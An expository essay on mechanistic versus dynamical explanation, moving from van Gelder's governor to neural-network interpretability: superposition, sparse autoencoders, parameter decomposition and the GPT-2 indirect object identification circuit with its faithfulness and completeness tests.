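Van Gelder thought that boxes would misdescribe the governor by suggesting that it measures, then calculates, then adjusts, when everything happens at once. They would also suggest that its parts send one another messages about speed and pressure. He rejected the idea that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, even though the two go up and down together. The angle is a cause of the speed as well as an effect of it, he argued, and the two match neatly only once the engine has settled. If the flywheel suddenly slows, the arms take time to drop, and the governor matters most during these periods.

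Van Gelder was answering researchers who believed that cognition is computation partly because they couldn't imagine what else it could be. He did not claim that the governor thinks. *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post that summarises his paper, retells his example of deciding to eat. On one theory, people calculate the value of each option and choose the highest. On another, hunger grows until the person approaches food, then shrinks once they have eaten. Equations describe these changes without any step in which the person compares options. By the time of *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), van Gelder was presenting this approach as a general rival to the view that cognitive agents are digital computers.

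William Bechtel gave the usual reply in 1998, which is that the governor does have parts with distinct jobs. The spindle passes on the engine's rotation, the arms turn rotation into a position, the linkage turns that position into a valve setting, and the valve controls the steam. An engineer can check each part separately. If someone disconnects the linkage, the same equation still describes the arms' motion, but the valve no longer moves. Even Wheeler, who sides with van Gelder, accepts that the governor allows "some form of decomposition". So van Gelder seems right that the governor has no steps or messages, but that doesn't mean it has no functional parts.

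It does divide differently from the programmer's solution, because the arms both register the speed and adjust the valve. This limits what the governor can do. When the arms are steady at some angle above zero, the first two terms of their equation cancel, so

(nω)² cos θ = g/l

With arms half a metre long, the spindle turns about 48 times a minute when the arms are at 40 degrees and 53 times a minute when they are at 50. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to open wider, which happens only when the arms are lower and the spindle turns more slowly. The governor therefore cannot keep the engine at exactly the same speed under different loads, although many accounts say it does. Weinberger thinks it is better described as matching the supply of steam to the load.

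No single part does this matching. Weinberger's example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Suppose 10 litres a minute run in and 10 run out. If someone widens the drain, more water runs out at first, but the level and the pressure then fall until the outflow is 10 litres a minute again. In the long run, the size of the drain affects only the depth. Someone who knew only that wider drains let out more water would predict the wrong long-run outflow. The right answer still follows from the parts and their connections, but finding it requires working out how they behave together.

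### Explanations that name no parts

*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (Silberstein and Chemero, 2012) argues that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience, which studies large networks of neurons, contains explanations that violate both. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, argues that defenders of mechanistic explanation must either keep this definition and admit that many biological systems fall outside it, or drop it and risk making "mechanism" too broad to be informative.

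The standard example of an explanation that names no parts is the model of finger movements that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People can move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If they go faster and faster, at some point their fingers abruptly switch to moving as mirror images. The model describes both fingers by one variable, φ, which says how far apart they are in their cycles:

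dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

At φ = 0 the fingers mirror each other, and at φ = 180° they move in parallel. A small departure δ from the parallel pattern changes at the rate (a − 4b)δ, so it dies away only if b is greater than a/4. The model assumes that b/a falls as people speed up. Once b/a is below 1/4, small departures grow and the fingers switch to the mirror pattern. Small departures from the mirror pattern always die away, so people who start with that pattern don't switch.

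David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that this model describes the switch but doesn't explain it. They held that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to the components, activities or organisation of a mechanism, and the relations between variables to causal relations in that mechanism. φ describes the fingers, and nobody had said what in the nervous system corresponds to a and b. Their criticism resembles Cummins's point that stating the McGurk effect doesn't explain it, but the finger model does somewhat more than restate an effect. It traces both the suddenness and the direction of the switch to one cause, a loss of stability, and it correctly predicted that the timing of the fingers would become more variable just before the switch, although it doesn't explain how the nervous system produces any of this.

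Kaplan and Craver's requirement also allows some poor explanations. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines dividing a neuron into four chunks along its length. A chemical signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last releases its own signal. Every variable corresponds to a real piece of the neuron and every arrow to a real cause, but the model is useless. Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists say explanations should use the proper parts but give no adequate test for which parts are proper.

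### The shape of a network

Charles Rathkopf argues that when scientists can't break a complex system into nearly independent parts, they can still summarise it by the pattern of its connections and use global properties of that pattern to explain what the system does.

Two such properties are path length and clustering. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of links one must cross to get from one to the other. A node's clustering is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist. Take six brain regions, A to F, that form two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a link from C to D. Region C has three neighbours, A, B and D. Of the three possible links among them, only A–B exists, so C's clustering is one third. Now replace the links B–C and D–F with B–D and C–F:

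| | Average path length | Average clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | 1.80 | 0.78 |
| After the swap | 1.67 | 0 |

Every region has as many links as it had before, so the two networks cannot be told apart from a list of only the regions and their numbers of links. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found in 1998 that the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* combines high clustering with short paths. Its clustering was 0.28, compared with 0.05 in a random network of the same size, but its average path was only slightly longer, at 2.65 links compared with 2.25. This helps explain how a signal could cross a network of mostly local connections in a few steps, but not how the worm finds food.

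These measures do not describe what any node does, but the investigator still has to divide the system into nodes before calculating them. In the worm, neurons are an obvious choice of node. In the human brain, researchers choose how large a region each node covers, and the results depend on that choice. Rathkopf's kind of explanation therefore does not assign functions to the parts, but it is less clear that it does without parts altogether.

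### Parts with equations

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen combine the two approaches in what they call dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers first identify the parts of a mechanism and what they do, then use equations to find out how the parts behave together. In the daily clock of fruit flies, for instance, a gene makes a protein that eventually suppresses the gene. A diagram of this loop can't show whether the protein level will rise and fall every day or settle at a constant value, because that depends on the delays and rates. Researchers need equations to work it out. But Bechtel and Abrahamsen don't count equations alone as a mechanistic explanation. They wrote in 2006 that equations "specify neither the component parts and operations of a mechanism" nor their organisation.

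Zednik, in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, objects that equations can describe parts. He also thinks researchers can discover mechanisms without starting from decomposition and localisation. *C. elegans* finds food by sweeping its head from side to side and gradually moving toward higher concentrations of a chemical. In 2010, Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery built a simulated worm with a few sensory and motor neurons, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for connections that made it follow the chemical. They found 77 successful circuits. The connections differed between circuits, but all 77 responded in the same way. A rise in concentration reduced the difference in activity between the motor neurons on the two sides and kept the worm on course, while a fall increased the difference and made it turn. The resulting movement changed what the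 worm sensed next.

This finding came from a pattern shared by whole circuits, before anyone had worked out which of the neurons in between carried the signal. Izquierdo and Randall Beer looked for those neurons in 2013. They took the worm's known wiring diagram and discarded neurons with weak or indirect connections until a small circuit remained. Its connecting neurons agreed with earlier experiments in which researchers had destroyed cells, although Izquierdo and Beer had not used that evidence to choose them. Zednik accepts that the real worm might work another way. He shows that researchers can reach the parts by an unusual route, but their explanation still divides the system into parts.

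Some of this dispute is about the word "mechanism". In another of Zednik's examples, a simulated agent moves from side to side to scan falling objects, then catches the circles and avoids the diamonds. Sixteen equations describe the agent and the object exactly, but Beer found it more illuminating to treat the agent, including its "brain", and the environment as two coupled components. Zednik calls this a mechanism that extends beyond the agent. Silberstein and Chemero could call it a dynamical explanation without either side having to change a prediction. The debate about mechanism sketches also depended partly on what counts as a part.

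Other disagreements are factual ones about the system, such as whether the governor's arms obey the same equation when disconnected from the valve, or whether a brain region responds to its inputs in the same way when its neighbours are inactive. If a component's behaviour changes so much that nothing learned about it in isolation applies in the whole system, Silberstein and Chemero have a real counterexample. The governor is not one, despite its feedback, because its arms obey the same equation with or without the valve.

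### States of the whole network

Mitchell wrote in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, her reply to van Gelder, that a full account of cognition would need both computation and dynamics, and would have to show how information-processing structures emerge in dynamical systems. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer gave a small example in 2007. They evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and relearn it whenever the pairing was reversed. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. When they recorded the activity of all three after each smell and each reward, the recordings fell into clusters, and the moves between clusters formed a simple flow chart whose boxes stood for states of the whole network rather than parts of it.

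Researchers can look for such states directly in a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each step:

h(t + 1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here h is the list of activations and x is the input. A fixed point is a state that the network stays in as long as the input doesn't change. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method for finding such points in 2013. For a network that runs in steps, it amounts to searching for states that make

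q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

zero or very small, then calculating whether small disturbances near each one grow or shrink.

Suppose a network has one neuron, h(t + 1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, it has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. A small disturbance doubles at each step near 0, but shrinks to about a sixth near the other two. The neuron can use these two stable points to store one yes-or-no answer. If it is at 0.96 and receives an input of −1 for one step, it drops to 0.72 and then climbs back. An input of −3 takes it to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. Sussillo and Barak trained a larger network to remember whether the last pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, and unstable ones between them that guided the network's state as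 it switched from one combination to another.

This analysis shows how many memories a network can store, how strong an input must be to replace one, and which errors noise is likely to cause. A list of neurons and their functions doesn't provide this information. The method works best when the input is constant or changes slowly. It is hard to apply to transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers and don't need to settle into a stable state.

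In 2025, Ann Huang and colleagues tested how similar networks become when trained on the same task. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks and compared their behaviour, dynamics and weights. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights less similar. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. A description of the dynamics may therefore hold for many networks whose connections differ, like the 77 worm circuits. But networks that perform equally well can have different dynamics, so researchers can't assume that what they find in one network is true of another.

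### Explaining how the network was made

In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can specify a network's architecture, objective (what training rewards) and learning rule so that it learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than by looking inside them after training. They conjectured that the same is true of brains.

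Two very small networks show what this sort of explanation can do. Both have to learn to copy a number. One multiplies its input by a single weight, w. The other multiplies it by two weights in succession, so what matters is their product, u. If both learn by gradient descent in very small steps, then

dw/dt = 1 − w  and  du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

provided the two weights start equal. The table gives the time each network takes if w and u both start at 0.001:

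| Value of w or u | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The network with one weight learns fastest at the start. The network with two weights hardly improves for a long time and then learns most of the task quickly, because each weight can change only slowly while the other is small. After training, both networks copy their input. Someone who examined only the trained weights could correctly describe what each one does and still not know why the two-weight network had learned so suddenly.

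Yedi Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in 2025, in a simplified form of attention that had to infer a rule from examples in its input. Attention heads normally compare tokens using two sets of weights, called queries and keys. When the researchers merged the two sets, the error dropped abruptly, once. When they kept the sets separate, the error fell in several drops, and after each one the model used more of the structure in its examples. Their equations explain why the ability develops in stages, at least in models simple enough to analyze mathematically.

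Lillicrap and Kording's proposal is less useful for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. The same code trained on French text and on Chinese text produces models that store different information, so the explanation must include the data. The data for a large language model are far too extensive to summarise in 100 lines. Even with the same data, different random starting weights can lead to different solutions. To explain a particular answer, researchers still have to look inside the model that gave it.

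## Choosing the parts of a neural network

A network's neurons, attention heads and layers are easy to tell apart. Engineers choose how many of each to build, but training determines what each one does, and it often gives one part several jobs or divides one job among several parts.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An investigator can't tell from this neuron's activity alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with the visual area MT, which represents both motion and depth, though motion and depth are more closely related than cats and cars.

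A single function can also involve many neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, examined a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 functions, one for each input. One neuron was enough to compute any one function, but giving each function its own neuron would have left 50 functions without one. Only a few inputs were active at a time, and the network seems to have done better by using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions.

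Attention heads can share work too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in which one head attends mostly to the previous token. Researchers usually call this a "previous token head", as if it did the job alone. But other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens, and the team found a small piece of the layer's weights that runs through several heads and affects all of them. When they removed it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply.

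### Three features in a plane

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A network that has to store three features there can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each arrow has length one, and the dot product of any two is −½. For arrows of this length, the dot product (also called the cosine similarity) is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

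Suppose the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃. The network stores them as the point x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that point with the feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. For the first feature this gives

max(0, x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃)

and the other two work the same way.

| Strengths stored | Dot products | Strengths read back |
|---|---|---|
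| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly because the threshold removes its negative interference with the other two. Two equally strong features each lose half their strength. If one is much weaker, it disappears, and three equally strong features cancel out completely.

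Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are on with probability 3p²(1 − p), which causes a total squared error of ½. All three are on with probability p³, which causes an error of 3. The average error is therefore

1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

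The network could instead give two of the features a dimension each and store nothing about the third. Its best output for the third is then always p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p).

| How often each feature is on | Average error, three features sharing the plane | Average error, two stored and one guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 33⅓% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
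| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Rare features almost never interfere with each other, so sharing the plane is far better. Most topics are rare in text. For example, few sentences mention a particular chemical element. A language model could therefore gain a lot from superposition.

If each axis of the plane is a neuron, both neurons respond to more than one feature, even though the features are as far apart as they can be. The second neuron has an activation of 0.87 when the second feature is on and −0.87 when the third is on. Neurons in this toy layer have no threshold, so their activations can be negative. Someone who studied one neuron at a time would call both polysemantic.

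Small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. In a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022, the directions of five features stored in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so one active feature weakly activates its neighbours unless the network subtracts a small bias. The evidence for large language models is less direct, because nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

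### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features in superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions from the activations. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network meant to do this. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of the entries to zero. Researchers call each entry a latent, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features it is supposed to match. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

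x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to how active the latents are. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. S(f) is often the sum of the latents' activations, which makes latents understate their features. For example, if a latent would reconstruct its feature perfectly with an activation of 1, and λ is 0.2, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is smallest when f is 0.9. Training could also lower this penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder directions very long, so researchers fix the length of the directions. A newer design, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

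The latents come without labels. To find out what one represents, researchers read the passages on which it is most active, or have a language model read them and write a short description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each description on 100 passages that activated its latent and 100 that didn't. The descriptions scored 0.72 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

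A good description doesn't guarantee that the network learned the feature. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still got plausible feature descriptions. The text itself has patterns, and even random weights preserve some of them.

### Do the latents belong to the network?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) called such a list canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (no entry could be divided further). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all for the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

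Their first method was to add latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, because it carried information the smaller SAE lacked. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were unlike any in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding a latent with a higher similarity usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice.

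A larger dictionary could add missing features, but it can also change the latents an SAE already has, which is a more serious problem. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE, including one just for digits. Leask and colleagues found that latents also combine. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". With nine latents, it can have one for every combination and activate only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the second solution even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

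To see whether latents in a large SAE are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 latents. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the pieces explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may include more than these pieces. The result also doesn't show that the network builds Einstein from them, because a direction can equal a sum of others without the network having added them.

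Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one to maximise their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder directions as when they compared decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

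Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, each from a different seed, and about 35 per cent of the latents in an average SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), however, had reported in an appendix that its SAEs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used fewer latents and a different activation function, both of which made SAEs more stable in their own tests.

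A larger study suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it appears from these numbers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75 per cent, and most latents turned up either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because the model was different and the SAEs had half as many latents.

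Removing some of the stable latents also damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable latents because these are active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Two SAEs can divide the same three-dimensional region along different axes. A direction equally close to all three axes of one set has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so a researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would report it as missing even though both SAEs cover the same region.

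Stability across seeds is therefore useful evidence, but it only rules out the possibility that the parts depend on chance differences in the starting weights. If the sparsity penalty favours a single part for "blue square" over separate parts for "blue" and "square", it will do so in all 96 runs.

### Dividing the weights instead

An SAE divides a network's activations. Other researchers divide its weights, as Csordás and colleagues did when they looked for modules. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list θ and look for components that add up to it:

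θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

They want as few components as possible to be necessary for any one input, and they want each component to be simple, which means that it should involve few layers and few directions. The three features in a plane show what such components look like. The weights that store the features are

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
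| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

We can divide this table into two rows, one for each neuron, or into three columns. The network needs both rows whenever the second or third feature is active, but it needs only one column for each active feature. When only the first feature is active, deleting either or both of the other columns would not change the result.

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimates how much each component contributes to an output and keeps only the k that contribute most. It then trains those components to reproduce the output by themselves. The method worked on three toy networks, but it has practical faults. Every component is as large as the whole network, researchers have to guess k in advance, and the gradient-based estimates are often poor.

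Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's stochastic parameter decomposition avoids these faults. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. For every input, small auxiliary networks predict how necessary each piece is, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training penalises high values of g. It also multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same, so pieces with g = 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination.

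The requirement about combinations rules out decompositions that are just lists of memorised answers. Someone could invent one component for each training example, give it whatever weights produce the right output, and add a last component to make the total correct. Switching on only the right component for each example would reproduce every output but explain nothing. The output goes wrong when the unnecessary components are also partly switched on, because they interfere.

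On the toy model of superposition, the method found one component for each feature, with five features in two dimensions and with 40 in ten. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, it found 100 components in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each function. The earlier method had divided the weights leading out into 100 components, but the newer one found a single component there, which the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues think the newer answer is correct and attribute the older one to a bad choice of k, but they admit that they had not known which to expect. They therefore could not check the result against a known answer, even in their own toy network.

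In 2026, Bushnaq and a larger team applied the method to a complete language model, the one in which attention to recent tokens is spread across heads. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. This version of the method also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, and trains the pieces to withstand them. The model used about 10,000 pieces in all, but only 205 on average for each token. In a separate test, the total number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 whether the researchers allowed half as many pieces as in the main run or four times as many. With transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, the total grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

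The result is still far from a complete account of the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that their method marked as necessary to any degree, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A 20-step search for harmful removals changed the output moderately, but a 320-step search wrecked the output, even though it altered only pieces that were supposed to be unnecessary. The researchers don't want complete resistance to such attacks, because an attacker can add up many tiny effects from unused parts of the network, but they have no firm rule for how much resistance is enough.

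Changing the random seed also changed the pieces. The directions they read and write had an average best-match similarity of about 0.5 between runs, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders reached 0.8 with their usual training, but only 0.44 when researchers trained them, like the pieces, to reproduce the model's final output. Dividing the weights seems to have solved the problem of dictionary size, at least in this model, but not the problem of seeds.

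### Is there one correct set of parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers should not have expected just one. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Someone studying a brain circuit treats a nerve cell's firing as a simple activity, while someone studying the cell treats it as a complicated mechanism of opening and closing channels. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs may then differ from the best one for detecting deception.

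Marcin Rabiza defends a similar view in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, which applies the strategy of decomposition and localisation to deep learning. In a network that recognises faces, early layers respond to edges, later ones to eyes and noses, and the last ones to whole faces, so the parts at one level are made of parts from the level below. Rabiza thinks that where an investigator stops dividing the network depends on practical interests. But he counts a pattern of activations as a part only if it represents a feature, and researchers often need to intervene on the network to show that it does.

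Braun and colleagues argue that one set of parts should be preferred over others. They assume that the shortest description of some data is the best. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but much longer than necessary, because it ignores the structure that training produced. If components add up to the network's weights, are simple, and only a few are needed for any given input, they think it is justified to call them the network's mechanisms. This argument gives researchers a reason to prefer some parts to others, whatever they want to use them for.

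What counts as "shortest" depends on how one measures length. Using fewer components may make each one more complicated, so researchers have to decide how to weigh the number of components against the simplicity of each. Bushnaq and colleagues say they still lack a general measure of how simple a component is. The principle can rule out bad decompositions, such as the list of memorised answers, but it may leave several good ones.

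Pluralism about levels explains the differences between SAEs of different sizes better than the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds. If one SAE has a latent for base64 and a larger one has separate latents for its letters and digits, both descriptions can be right, just as a body can be described in terms of organs or cells. But two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data from different seeds, do not describe different levels, and no purpose would give a researcher reason to prefer one seed to the other.

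One toy network in the 2025 paper by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggests how some of these differences could arise. It has a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged. For any two perpendicular directions in the plane, u and v, each of length one,

uuᵀ + vvᵀ = I

where I is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. The method divided this layer into two pieces, as it should, but any other perpendicular pair would have added up to the same matrix. There is no fact about which pair the network uses, because it uses the whole plane. Something similar may be true of the unstable latents in GPT-2, which cover much the same region in every run. If so, labels for the separate directions describe a choice that the method made, and only a label for the whole region would describe the network.

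## Building and testing a circuit explanation

Once researchers have chosen a set of parts, they have to show which ones carry out a particular task, and how. In the best-known attempt, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads as the parts and explained how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Today's models are far larger, but this is still the clearest example of how researchers build a circuit explanation and what can go wrong.

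### The missing name

The natural next word is "Mary", since John is giving the drink. In grammar, the person who receives it is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. An easy way to do this is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues therefore had a plausible functional analysis before they looked inside the model.

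To score the model, they used its logits, the numbers it assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. The difference between two logits determines how much likelier one token is than the other:

P(Mary) ÷ P(John) = e^(logit of Mary − logit of John)

The average difference across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the same model and task. The most likely explanation is that it used a stricter score. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so a sentence still counted as a success if the model gave "the" or "her" a higher probability than either name.

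### Finding the heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Activation patching measures what a head contributes by replacing its activation with the value it has on another input:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Claire gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
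3. Run the original sentence again, substituting the saved output for the head's own.
4. See how far the logit difference has moved.

If the difference falls, the head's output contained something useful. But the head may have raised the score for "Mary" itself, or it may have sent information to a later head that did. Wang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a variant called path patching, which makes the substitution only along chosen routes, for example from the head straight to the logits. They started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) raised the difference most. Four earlier heads influenced where those three attended, and several still earlier heads sent information to those four.

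The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | Attention runs | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
| Previous token | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
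| S-inhibition | From the end of the sentence to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the end to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | From the end to "Mary" | Lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Patching shows that a head matters, but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues needed other evidence for the heads' roles. The name movers gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. Wang and colleagues also calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This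 is good evidence that they copy names in general, because the calculation doesn't depend on how well the model does the task.

The S-inhibition heads might make the name movers avoid the word "John" or the place where "John" first appeared. Using sentences in which these two signals pointed to different names, Wang and colleagues found that both matter but the place matters more. Altering only the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8 per cent of that drop. Much of the information passed along this part of the circuit is therefore about position in the sentence, which could not be inferred from the three-step recipe.

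The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer by GPT-5 that names the main groups of heads. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research, and it describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering John's score directly, when they actually redirect attention. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may just be recalling it, so the task is no longer a good test of automated circuit finding.

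### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) for that of the circuit alone. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original 3.56. But the researchers had left all the neurons in place. Removing the neuron layers one at a time did little harm, except for the first, whereas removing every layer after the first made the model unable to do the task. The 87 per cent is therefore the score of 26 heads together with a full set of neurons whose contribution remained unexplained.

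A faithful circuit may also leave out a duplicate. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, and an investigator finds only one. That circuit works perfectly by itself, yet the explanation omits half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore required completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

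should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should react in the same way to the same damage. They also required minimality, which means that for each head there must be some set K such that, once K has gone, removing the head as well makes a real difference. If we score a working model as 1 and a broken one as 0, the example comes out like this:

| | Explanation with one circuit | Explanation with both |
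|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0 | 0 |
| Gap after removing the first circuit from explanation and model | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of then removing a part of the second circuit | not applicable | 1 |

The middle row exposes the missing circuit, and the last row shows that the second circuit is not padding.

Nobody can check completeness fully, because 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found small gaps. They then used a search that added heads to K one by one to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's score. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what these sets had in common. The circuit did better on minimality, though some heads only just passed, with an effect of about 1 per cent of the original score.

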